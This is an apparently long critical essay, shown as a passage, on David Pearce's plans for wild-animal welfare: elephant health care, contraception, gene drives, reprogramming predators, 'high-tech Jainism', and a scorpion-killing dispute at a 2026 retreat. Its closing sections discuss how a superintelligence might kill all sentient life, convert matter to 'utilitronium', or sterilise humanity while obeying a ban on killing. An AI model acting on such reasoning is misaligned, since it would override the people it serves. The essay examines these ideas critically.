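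Food could easily take up much of the budget. An adult elephant eats over 200 kilograms of vegetation a day, or about 20 tonnes in a 100-day drought. If, for illustration, a tonne cost $150 to buy and deliver, feeding one elephant through the drought would take $3,000 of its $5,000. A drought that affected one elephant in ten would require a million tonnes of food, much of it for places without good roads. Pearce may still be right that $5,000 is too much in an ordinary year, since most elephants would need little care.

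Pearce is much too optimistic about the timescale. He thinks the service could cover all of Africa's elephants in "one or two years" if there were an international consensus. Even to finish in two years, vets would have to find, dart and chip nearly 700 elephants every day. Forest elephants are so hard to see that surveyors count them from DNA in their dung.

### Why food without contraception fails

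In good conditions, elephant numbers can grow by 4 to 5% a year. At that rate, a herd doubles in about 14 to 18 years and would be seven to eleven times as large after 50. A park that fed its hungry elephants and did nothing else would soon have many more elephants to feed, and they would strip the trees that other animals need. The health service would speed up this growth by saving calves.

Pearce therefore relies on immunocontraception, which uses a vaccine to prevent pregnancy. The vaccine, pZP, contains proteins from the coating of pig eggs. A vaccinated female elephant makes antibodies that attach to her own eggs and keep sperm out.

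The best-known field programme began in 2000 with a small free-roaming population at Makalali, a private reserve in South Africa. Delsink, van Altena and colleagues report in *Implementing immunocontraception in free-ranging African elephants at Makalali conservancy* (2007) that a cow who is not pregnant becomes infertile from the first vaccination. Cows who are already pregnant still have their calves, so births can continue for about 22 months, the length of an elephant pregnancy. The researchers saw little social disruption. Darting from a helicopter disturbed the herds less than darting from the ground, and people could approach the elephants again within a day.

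In 2005 the programme cost 880 to 1,000 rand (roughly $150) per elephant, including the helicopter and the vet. At that price, vaccinating every elephant in Africa would cost $75 million a year, or 3% of Pearce's budget, though only some of the cows would need it. Contraception is the part of his plan with the best evidence, and one of the cheapest.

If nearly all calves survived, each elephant cow could have only about two in her lifetime without the herd growing, whereas she would normally have one every four or five years. Most cows would then need the vaccine for most of their adult lives, and would live in families with very few calves. The few years of observation at Makalali can't show how that would affect them. Helicopters are also of little use above a rainforest.

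Most African elephants do not need contraception, because overcrowding is a problem only in particular parks. IUCN's assessments found that forest elephants declined by more than 86% in 31 years and savanna elephants by at least 60% in 50 years, mainly because of poaching and habitat loss. Pearce mentions poaching, but his list of services does not include protection against it, which would be the most useful service for many elephants.

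### Animals with many young

An elephant cow usually has one calf at a time, but a female cod can lay millions of eggs. If the cod population is stable, on average only two of her young live to breed. Suppose she lays a million eggs in her life and a health service saves one in a thousand of the young that would have died. About 1,000 would then survive instead of two, and the population would grow 500-fold in one generation. The only way to help such animals without causing a worse famine is to prevent nearly all births. It is uncertain how much suffering this would avoid, because many of the young die so early that they may never feel anything.

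Paying for each animal's care is also impossible on this scale. In the slides for *Blueprint for a Pan-Species Welfare State* (2025), Pearce says hundreds of billions of wild animals die of predation and starvation every year. Spending $5,000 on each of just 100 billion animals would cost $500 trillion, several times what the world economy produces in a year. Even $1 trillion a year, 400 times his elephant budget, would cover only 200 million animals at that rate. A welfare state for all species therefore needs a method that costs almost nothing per animal.

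### Gene drives

Pearce believes gene drives are that method. A gene drive is a genetic element inherited more often than chance would predict, so it can spread through a wild population even if it doesn't benefit the animals that carry it. An animal normally has two copies of each gene and passes a given copy to about half of its young. An engineered drive uses CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen place, to cut the chromosome that lacks the drive. The cell repairs the break by copying the drive into the gap. Both chromosomes now carry the drive, so nearly all the young inherit it, and the copying repeats in each of them.

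If a fraction *p* of the gene copies in one generation contain the drive, a perfect drive raises that fraction to 1 − (1 − *p*)² in the next. Starting at 1%, it rises to 2%, 4% and 8%, and passes 99% after nine generations. An elephant generation lasts about 25 years, so this would take about 225 years, which agrees with Pearce's estimate that gene drives alone would need two or three centuries to help elephants. He expects them to take two or three decades in small vertebrates and two or three years in fast-breeding insects. A health service like the one for elephants would be easiest to provide for big animals with few young, in which gene drives work slowest.

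Pearce would spread variants of SCN9A, a gene that affects sensitivity to pain, through whole species. They would be similar to variants that some people have, which make pain mild but still useful as a warning. He puts the cost at $10,000 or less per species and several hundred million dollars for a happy biosphere, which is less than the elephant service would cost for one year. These sums can only cover the laboratory work. Pearce also wants pilot studies, computer models, regulation and long-term monitoring for every species, and those would cost far more.

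The biology is uncertain too. Animals that feel less pain may take more risks and die younger. In that case, natural selection would favour animals in which the gene drive had stopped working, and Pearce accepts that people would have to keep releasing new versions of it. Variants of SCN9A also affect the sense of smell, which many animals need to find food and avoid danger. Brian Tomasik, who writes about wild animal suffering, replied to Pearce that lower pain sensitivity across all animals would dramatically change ecosystems (*Will gene drives reduce wild animal suffering*, Reducing Suffering). Making pain milder would also do little to help an animal dying of hunger or thirst. Pearce proposes to change genes for mood as well, but a mouse that felt content while starving might stop looking for food.

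The most advanced gene drives have a simpler purpose than making wild mammals happier. Malaria researchers have built one that makes female mosquitoes infertile. It only has to break a gene that the mosquitoes need, and it has wiped out caged populations in 7 to 11 generations. Kevin Esvelt, one of the inventors of CRISPR-based gene drives, takes the larger aim seriously and asks whether people who could prevent animal suffering in nature, but choose not to, are responsible for it. But he also considers himself morally responsible for all the consequences of his invention. In the MIT Media Lab's *Gene drive should be a nonprofit technology*, he argues that only nonprofits should develop gene drives for the foreseeable future.

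### What to do about lions

A lion cannot live on plants, so feeding a starving lion means more dead zebras. In *Reprogramming Predators* (BLTC Research, 2009), Pearce sets out two solutions. People could give predators contraceptives and let them die out, or change them so that they no longer kill. He notes that people put down a dog that kills a toddler, without thinking it wicked, but watch on television as a lion suffocates a zebra. He does not blame the lion, which has no choice and no idea what the zebra feels.

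His 2025 slides divide the second solution into two stages. At first, wardens would keep predators apart from their prey and feed them cultured meat. Later, geneticists would "herbivorize" the predators, altering their genomes so they could live on plants. Pearce's preference is more radical. In an interview for the website io9, *Engineering Compassionate Ecosystems* (Dvorsky, 2014), he said he was not convinced that such predators needed to survive in any form.

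The first stage is conceivable for lions. Pearce puts their African population at about 30,000. If each eats five kilograms of meat a day, they need about 55,000 tonnes a year. That is the planned output of five or six factories like the one that bankrupted Believer Meats. Wardens would also have to build fences and give contraceptives to the zebras, antelope and buffalo whose numbers lions now limit.

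Pearce underestimates how many other predators there are when he wrongly says that most vertebrate species are vegetarian. If we count insects and worms as animals, all snakes, nearly all adult frogs and a great many fish and birds eat other animals, and nobody could deliver cultured meat to them all.

He offers two pieces of evidence for the second stage. Scientists have steered rats by stimulating the pleasure centres of their brains, and he thinks similar implants could teach a lion not to hunt. In Kenya, a lioness named Kamunyak adopted baby oryx antelopes at least six times between 2002 and 2004. But one unusual lioness doesn't show that anyone can find a gene for such behaviour, and she still needed meat. A plant-eating lion would require different teeth, a different gut and a different metabolism. Pearce wrote that the expertise was "probably a few decades away at most". His website,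 HedWeb, has since published a more cautious, unsigned successor to his essay on gene drives. *Gene Drives & the Engineering of a Kinder Biosphere* (2026) calls changing carnivores "far beyond current technical capability" and says that a responsible attempt would take geological timescales.

### Humans and farm animals first?

Many people will say that Africa should have a welfare state for its human population before it has one for elephants. Pearce replies that sentience rather than species should decide who gets help. He also points out that hospitals spend about $100,000 to save one baby born at 23 weeks, so in practice nobody waits until the most urgent needs have been met.

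The objection does not depend on speciesism, however. Charity evaluators usually estimate that spending around $5,000 on malaria prevention saves a child's life. Pearce's service would spend as much on each elephant every year, and many of those elephants would have been fine without it. Someone who cares equally about elephants and children should still fund malaria prevention first. She might also fund the cheapest elephant services, such as contraception in a park that would otherwise shoot its surplus elephants.

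Pearce finds the objection that we should help farmed animals first "more compelling". He more or less accepts it in his 2025 slides, which say that humans will not systematically help wild animals until they stop harming captive ones. The figures support this order. The annual budget for elephants is 34 times what investors put into cultured meat in 2025, and farms kill tens of billions of animals a year, which people could prevent by not breeding them. But putting farmed animals first is no reason to ignore wild animals for ever.

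### Would they still be wild?

Critics also say that an elephant that receives medical care is no longer wild. Pearce answers that people who wear clothes and take medicine are no less human. He wants animals to be "free-living", by which he means neither caged nor abandoned to nature. Some animal-rights advocates reject this, and Vegan Place's *One Struggle, One Light* argues that free-living animals should be free of all human management, "whether cruel or protective".

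Pearce's reply works well for vaccines and drought relief, which leave an elephant free to go where she likes and live with her family. Contraception interferes more, because it takes away something she might want. Pearce defends it by saying that otherwise she may have to watch her calf starve, or wardens may shoot her whole family. This is a good defence in an overcrowded park, but it doesn't apply elsewhere. His reply is weakest for a lion that has an implant in its brain, eats from a trough and never hunts, since humans would control almost everything it did. Pearce says that a reformed lion has lost nothing that matters morally, just as a cured human psychopath would not have. Even if he is right, it would be hard to call such a lion free.

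### The dispute with conservation biology

Ecologists warn that nobody understands ecosystems well enough to redesign them. Practical Ethics' *Should we intervene in nature to help animals* (2014), a post on an Oxford University blog, replies that "intervention" should mean cautious and informed interference, so ignorance is no reason to oppose it. It adds that people have vaccinated wild animals against rabies and tuberculosis for decades. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks every intervention must go wrong, but defining intervention as informed leaves open whether anyone could know enough to redesign a food web. Rabies vaccination and contraceptive darts have narrow effects, and a government can stop using them. A gene drive copies itself and crosses borders, so a mistake could spread to every member of a species before anyone noticed. Pearce suggests holding a second drive in reserve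 to reverse the first, but it could not bring back other species that had died out in the meantime.

Pearce and conservationists also value different things, so better ecological knowledge would not settle the whole dispute. Conservation biology aims to preserve species and ecosystems. In the slides of a 2012 talk, *Conservation Biology Versus Compassionate Biology*, Pearce asks whether species matter at all or only "individual subjects of experience", and he told io9 that only individuals have interests. Many environmental philosophers agree that individuals matter but think that species and ecosystems do too. These philosophers would see a great loss if the last elephants died painlessly and equally happy antelope took their place, but Pearce's principle gives no reason to regret it.

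Pearce also argues that every lion uses resources that could have supported gentler animals. But an elephant eats 200 kilograms of plants a day, enough to feed a herd of small antelope, so the same argument could count against the animals his health service is meant to save. He admits that the argument applies even to humans as they are now.

Conservationists and Pearce can sometimes agree in practice. When a fenced park has too many elephants, conservationists want to protect the trees and Pearce wants to prevent starvation and the shooting of whole families, so both have reason to prefer the vaccine used at Makalali. They would disagree about forest elephants, which are critically endangered. Conservationists want as many calves as possible so that the species recovers, but Pearce's principle supports more births only if the calves are likely to have good lives.

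## High-tech Jainism: the scorpions of Tepoztlán and the rule against killing

Pearce wants to reduce suffering on farms and in the wild, but he named his programme after a religion whose first rule is to do no harm. These aims conflict when killing one animal might prevent suffering elsewhere. Pearce faced a small version of this conflict in 2026 in a Mexican house with scorpions on its walls.

### Ahimsa in Jainism

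Jains follow 24 teachers called Jinas, or "conquerors", who mastered their own passions. The most recent, Mahavira, lived in north-east India about 2,600 years ago. As Vallely (2016) explains in *Vulnerability & Transcendence*, Jains believe that every living being has an eternal soul, which karma ties to a cycle of rebirth. Harming others adds to that karma, so ahimsa, the principle of not harming living beings, purifies the person who practises it as well as protecting others.

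Monks and nuns vow complete nonviolence, while lay Jains avoid unnecessary violence. Chapple (2015) writes in *Inherent Value without Nostalgia* that a monk walking between villages may not even point a finger, in case he frightens an animal. Lay Jains pay for many of India's animal shelters. Some shelters in Gujarat have insect rooms, where people bring dust swept from their homes because it may contain insects. Staff sometimes add grain, and when a room is full they lock it for up to fifteen years so that everything inside can die naturally.

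Jains rank living things by how many senses they have, from plants and microbes, which have only touch, up to birds, reptiles and mammals, which have all five. Humans have a special place because only they can reflect on their lives and restrain themselves, and so escape rebirth. But Vallely stresses that moral worth comes from the soul, which all living things have, and not from the ability to reason.

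### What Pearce keeps and what he leaves out

Pearce also denies that moral worth depends on reason, but he bases it on sentience, without appealing to souls or karma. In *High-Tech Jainism*, an interview by Davis (2023), he calls Jain metaphysics "colourful" and "pre-scientific", and thinks a course in molecular genetics would be more useful to his followers. He rejects the Jain belief that plants are conscious, calling plant sentience "a hoax" in the forum thread *Transhumanism with Guest Speaker David Pearce* (2021).

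The traditional Jain diet excludes meat and eggs but allows milk. Pearce would go further and end dairy farming as well as slaughter. Saucier, in *Ecology of Love and Avoidance*, finds modern Jains applying Western ideas of animal rights to their traditional doctrine. Some Jains have given up milk because dairy farms send calves and worn-out cows to slaughter.

Jains and Pearce differ most over predators. A charity bird hospital in Delhi, founded by Jains in 1929, treats thirty or more injured birds a day but turns away birds of prey because they harm other creatures. Its staff refuse to help predators kill, but they don't try to stop predation. In a Jain story retold by Chapple, two monks persuade a lion to give up hunting. He starves to death, goes to heaven and is later reborn as Mahavira. Believers can see this as a happy ending because the lion's soul lives on. Pearce offers no afterlife,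 so his lions would need cultured meat or genetic changes to survive without hunting. He told Davis that traditional Jainism has no answer to the food chain, and the "high-tech" in "high-tech Jainism" refers to the technology he proposes as an answer.

### Where the name comes from

In a footnote to his 2015 elephant paper, Pearce defines high-tech Jainism as a secular ethic like the Jains', which people would use modern technology to practise towards all sentient beings. The earliest text that certainly contains the phrase is The World Transformed's essay *High-Tech Jainism* (2014). Most of the essay is about redesigning human genes for happiness, and it ends with a proposal to rescue suffering animals on other planets.

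Pearce may have used the phrase before 2014, the date he and his co-author now give. The elephant essay on his website is signed 2012 and opens with the heading "High-Tech Jainism?". But he updated it in 2015, and the paragraph that uses the phrase also calls the CRISPR revolution "only a few years old", a remark that must have been added after 2012. The long extracts that Stafforini posted in August 2012 skip that part of the essay, so they neither confirm nor refute the 2014 date.

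Pearce says openly that "high-tech Jainism" is a brand. He told Davis that "negative utilitarianism" sounds bleak, and that anyone who admits to it soon has to discuss blowing up the world instead of practical ways to reduce suffering. R. N. Smart raised the world-destruction objection in 1958, and Toby Ord repeats it in *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian*. People associate Jains with sweeping insects out of their path, so the new name makes Pearce sound less like someone planning to destroy the world. He also wants to show that ending predation need not mean exterminating predators.

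Pearce considered "high-tech Buddhism" but thinks the Buddha left a loophole. Monks could eat meat that people gave them as alms, and others could then argue that eating an animal that is already dead kills nobody. Pearce says the Buddha "didn't think like a lawyer", and he blames the loophole for the fact that fewer than half of the world's Buddhists are vegetarian. But the Jain exception for milk is open to the same criticism, since people who drink milk can also argue that nobody killed an animal for it.

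### Why would a negative utilitarian forbid killing?

A negative utilitarian has to explain why he would forbid a killing that reduces suffering. Pearce answers that people are bad at recognising such killings because they make mistakes and favour themselves. If the law let them kill whenever they calculated that suffering would fall, they would often kill when it did not. A law that treats all sentient life as sacred would prevent a few justified killings and many more unjustified ones, so he expects it to reduce suffering overall. Pearce does not believe that life is sacred, and in the 2021 forum thread he called the idea a "fiction" that the law should adopt because the alternative would probably be worse.

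His co-author on the scorpion essay, Andrés Gómez Emilsson, compares this with the philosopher R. M. Hare's view that people should calculate consequences when choosing moral rules but follow those rules almost automatically in daily life. Gómez Emilsson adds that each exception makes the next one easier to justify.

Pearce's evidence is the history of the twentieth century. It is a good reason not to let governments decide which people should die, but it has little bearing on a vet who puts down a dog in pain. Such killings usually reduce suffering, but a strict rule against killing would forbid them. Pearce himself makes exceptions. In his July 2026 manifesto, he supports "opt-out cryothanasia" for old people who realise they won't live until ageing is curable. Doctors would end their lives early and freeze their bodies in the hope of reviving them. Pearce presents this as a way to save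 lives, but if revival never becomes possible, doctors will have killed people merely because they did not opt out.

In the same manifesto he calls himself a "dark, depressive, button-pressing negative utilitarian". The button refers to a thought experiment. Harris (2003), in *Organ procurement*, asks whether anyone who could painlessly end all sentient life by pressing a button would be obliged to do so. Pearce can say yes and still want a law against killing, because the law is for fallible people with imperfect means. A real attempt to end all life would cause terrible suffering and probably leave survivors, but the imaginary button works perfectly. His position is consistent, but it would no longer protect life if someone had such a button.

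Matti Häyry, another negative utilitarian, builds protection against killing into the theory itself. In *Exit duty generator*, he counts frustrating a person's autonomous choice to go on living as a separate harm, as bad as suffering. On his view it is usually wrong to kill someone who has made that choice, even if her death would minimise suffering. This would rule out pressing the button while anyone objected. But it directly protects only beings that can make such a choice, which excludes scorpions.

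### The scorpions of Tepoztlán

Gómez Emilsson works at the Qualia Research Institute (QRI), which studies consciousness and has Pearce on its board. In 2026 he ran an eight-week retreat for eleven people in Tepoztlán, in the Mexican state of Morelos. *High-Tech Jainism*, which he wrote with Pearce, reports that the residents found eight or nine scorpions indoors in 21 nights. Using an ultraviolet torch, which makes scorpions glow, they saw five on the garden walls in three minutes. The animals were almost certainly *Centruroides limpidus*, a bark scorpion that stings more people than any other scorpion species in Mexico. Its sting is very painful and occasionally kills, mostly small children and the elderly.

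The household agreed that whoever found a scorpion would put on shoes, tell someone, slow the animal with a jet of soapy water and alcohol, crush it with a stick and flush it away. The killing dismayed Pearce, who carries beetles outdoors on a folded tissue, though the scorpions themselves did not worry him.

Gómez Emilsson replied that Pearce was acting as if his future world had already arrived. Someone who carries a scorpion outside on a magazine risks only his own safety, but an organiser who makes this the rule for everyone puts other people at risk. Some guests would be sedated, or so deep in meditation that they might not notice a scorpion in a shoe. Gómez Emilsson feared that one of them would be stung, fall asleep and miss the hours when a doctor could help. Pearce had accepted something similar in 2009, when he wrote in *Reprogramming Predators* that "ugly compromises are inevitable"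 during the transition (BLTC Research).

Pearce's antispeciesism does not by itself rule out killing a scorpion. It asks for equal care for beings of equivalent sentience, and he does not think arthropods are as sentient as people. Killing a scorpion might even reduce total suffering, since scorpions live by killing insects. Pearce has made a similar point about tigers, arguing that well-fed ones go on to "terrorise more herbivores". His objection to killing scorpions therefore has to rest on the rule against killing.

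Jainism gives Pearce the most support on the rule against killing. One of the oldest Jain scriptures, the *Acaranga Sutra*, condemns people who kill animals because the animals have wounded them or will wound them. The household was killing scorpions for the second reason. Gómez Emilsson appealed instead to a Buddhist story about a ship's captain who kills a robber to save five hundred merchants and accepts the bad karma. The story allows killing when the need is great enough and the killer regrets it. Pearce preferred Jainism to Buddhism because Buddhism allows this kind of flexibility.

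### Checking the risk

Gómez Emilsson estimated the danger with the help of Claude, an AI model, and calls the result a back-of-the-envelope guess. The lower of his two estimates starts from Mexico's official rate of 234 stings per 100,000 people a year, doubles it for Morelos, and divides it by ten because the guests were careful adults in a solid house. For eleven people over 56 days, this gives about a 0.08% chance that anyone is stung. This estimate is probably too low, because the official figure counts only people who go to a clinic.

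The higher estimate uses the household's own sightings. At 8.5 scorpions in 21 nights, residents would see about 23 in 56 days. Gómez Emilsson guesses that a third of these would come within reach of someone, and that 6% of such encounters would end in a sting if nobody took precautions. That gives 23 × ⅓ × 0.06, or about 0.45 expected stings. Some retreats would have two or more stings and others none, so the chance of at least one is lower: 1 − e^(−0.45), or about 36%. He gives it as 45%, which would require about 0.6 expected stings. His other figures are too high by a similar margin:

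| At least one case in the group, without precautions | Gómez Emilsson and Pearce | Recalculated from their inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Sting | 45% | 36% |
| Severe pain | about 40% | 32% |
| Lost day of practice | about 25% | 20% |
| Panic during meditation or a drug experience | about 20% | 17% |
| Trip to an emergency room | over 10% | 9% |

The correction doesn't change the argument much, since a one-in-three chance of a sting is still worth preventing. Two other claims are more doubtful. Gómez Emilsson writes that about 99.8% of stings would be painful but not a medical emergency, yet in his model he assumes that 15% would cause symptoms throughout the body and that 20% would send someone to hospital. He also concludes that the scorpions are at most about as likely to kill anyone as the daily walk across the main road, which he estimates would kill seven people per million over the retreat.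 On his inputs, this is true of a healthy adult, whose risk is about two in a million. But he assumes that one sting in 3,000 would kill a vulnerable person, whose risk is then about fourteen in a million, twice that of the walk. This strengthens his case for taking precautions, because he was worried about vulnerable guests.

But none of these figures shows that the household had to kill the scorpions. Gómez Emilsson expects the full set of precautions to halve the risk, but that set also includes checking shoes, keeping beds away from walls and searching with the torch, and he does not estimate how much the killing adds. Five scorpions were found on the garden walls in three minutes, so crushing one every two or three days would hardly reduce their numbers. Whether killing is necessary depends on whether people can carry a scorpion outside as safely as they can crush it.

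Gómez Emilsson had told Pearce that he would accept a method that was cheap and about 99.9% effective. A guest's wish for a painless trap led him to a catching stick with soft bristles that close around the animal and hold it half a metre from the user's hand. He decided to order several, and his first choice would now be to carry scorpions outside. Killing would remain the fallback when the stick couldn't work, such as when a fast scorpion was disappearing under furniture. When he wrote, nobody had tested the stick on these scorpions, so he did not know whether it met his standard. Pearce's objection had still improved the plan, although the household did not adopt his rule against killing.

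### Humans as the scorpions

Gómez Emilsson and Pearce argue that if we would want mercy from a future superintelligence, we owe mercy to the scorpion. Such a being might be as far above humans as humans are above scorpions, and it would find us limited, occasionally dangerous and unable to defend ourselves against it. Davis records Pearce making the same point in 2023: "humans may be like bugs. Bugs matter."

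This has some force as an argument about consistency. A person who thinks that greater intelligence entitles humans to kill scorpions for convenience cannot complain on principle if something more intelligent kills her for its own convenience. She can still argue that humans differ from scorpions in other ways, since humans can understand a threat, make promises and ask to be spared, and a superintelligence could bargain with them.

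The essay also suggests that sparing scorpions could make humans safer, because developers who asked machines to respect life would be more believable if people visibly respected it themselves. This argument is much weaker, since a superintelligence would have no obvious reason to copy our treatment of scorpions unless its developers trained it to follow the same principle. Pearce also thinks digital computers cannot be sentient, so on his view a digital superintelligence could not feel compassion for us, and someone would have to build the restraint in.

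The comparison is also less comforting because the household will still crush a scorpion it can't catch safely. A superintelligence with the same policy would spare humans when that was easy and kill them when they endangered something it valued more.

### "In law and in code"

At a conference in February 2026, Pearce proposed a rule that would treat every sentient being's life as sacred, "both in law and in code". He wants to prevent a superintelligence built to abolish suffering from killing everything that can suffer, and one built to maximise happiness from turning everything, humans included, into blissful matter called utilitronium. His other safeguard is to make people genetically happier, so that everyone loves life and nobody wants to end it.

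Pearce used to favour the second outcome more. In Stafforini's 2012 forum thread, he said he had left his views on why a superintelligence "should launch a utilitronium shockwave" out of the elephant essay because they might damage its credibility. Three weeks later he was content to leave the question to "our distant descendants". He may have changed his mind since, but people who hear him praise the sanctity of life have reason to ask whether he intends that sanctity to be permanent.

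The legal half of the proposal has a Jain precedent. According to Chapple, King Kumarapala of Gujarat made Jainism the state religion in the twelfth century and passed extensive laws to protect animals. Building the rule into AI is harder, because developers mostly train advanced systems on examples and feedback and cannot simply write a moral rule into them. Pearce does not explain in his slides how developers should do this or what would count as a violation.

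The proposal leaves open whether the machine must only avoid killing or must also prevent others from killing. A Jain monk is responsible for his own conduct, and he can keep his vow while lions hunt. If the rule worked the same way, a superintelligence could obey it and leave every slaughterhouse open. If the machine had to stop all killing, it would need to control every farmer and predator on Earth. It could also hardly build a road without crushing insects, so developers would have to let it weigh some lives against others, which the rule was meant to prevent.

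The rule also has to fit Pearce's plan to alter every species. He sees no conflict, because contraceptives and gene drives can change or end a species without killing any individual. He wrote in 2021 that he wouldn't be sad if the cat family were "peaceably allowed to go extinct". In his slides, he asks whether Darwinian life should be "reprogrammed or retired", and then asks what the difference is. The difference is very important for a rule that is supposed to save humanity from a machine, because a superintelligence could make all humans painlessly infertile, look after them until they died, and so end human life without breaking a rule against killing.

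A writer for The New Atlantis raised a related objection to Pearce's plans for nature, arguing that reprogramming something as complex as the biosphere would essentially destroy it, much as burning a leaf does more than change its oxygen content. This is too strong if the animals survive and live better. But Pearce accepts a version of the objection for humans. He writes that superintelligence and superhappiness would turn each of us into "a different creature", and he does not think this matters. Many people would think it does, and a rule against killing would not protect them from such a change. They would also need a rule against changing them without their consent.

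In 2004, Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed that a superintelligence should do what humans would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be, an idea he called coherent extrapolated volition. In *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning*, the philosopher Adrià Moret objects that this counts only the wishes of living humans, so animals would depend on how much humans turned out to care about them. He compares it to a machine that counted only the wishes of men, or of one company's chief executive, and left everyone else to hope for their goodwill. He would include all sentient beings directly.

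Moret's main fear is suffering on an astronomical scale, for example if humans spread wild animals to other planets or ran simulations full of conscious minds. He includes possible digital minds, which Pearce excludes. His proposal is also more flexible than a ban on killing, since it is meant to consider everything that matters to a being, including its freedom and its future. But somebody would have to work out what a scorpion would want if it knew more, and how to weigh that against the wishes of the crickets it eats. Moret says there may be stronger reasons against trying to build such a machine.

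He has since co-written a more modest proposal. Tse, Moret and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment*, argue that AI systems should prevent harm to animals when this "does not involve significant costs". The household in Tepoztlán made a similar decision, sparing the scorpions because a catching stick is cheap. The standard is realistic for today's AI systems. If a superintelligence applied the same standard to humans, our safety would depend on how little it had to give up to keep us alive.
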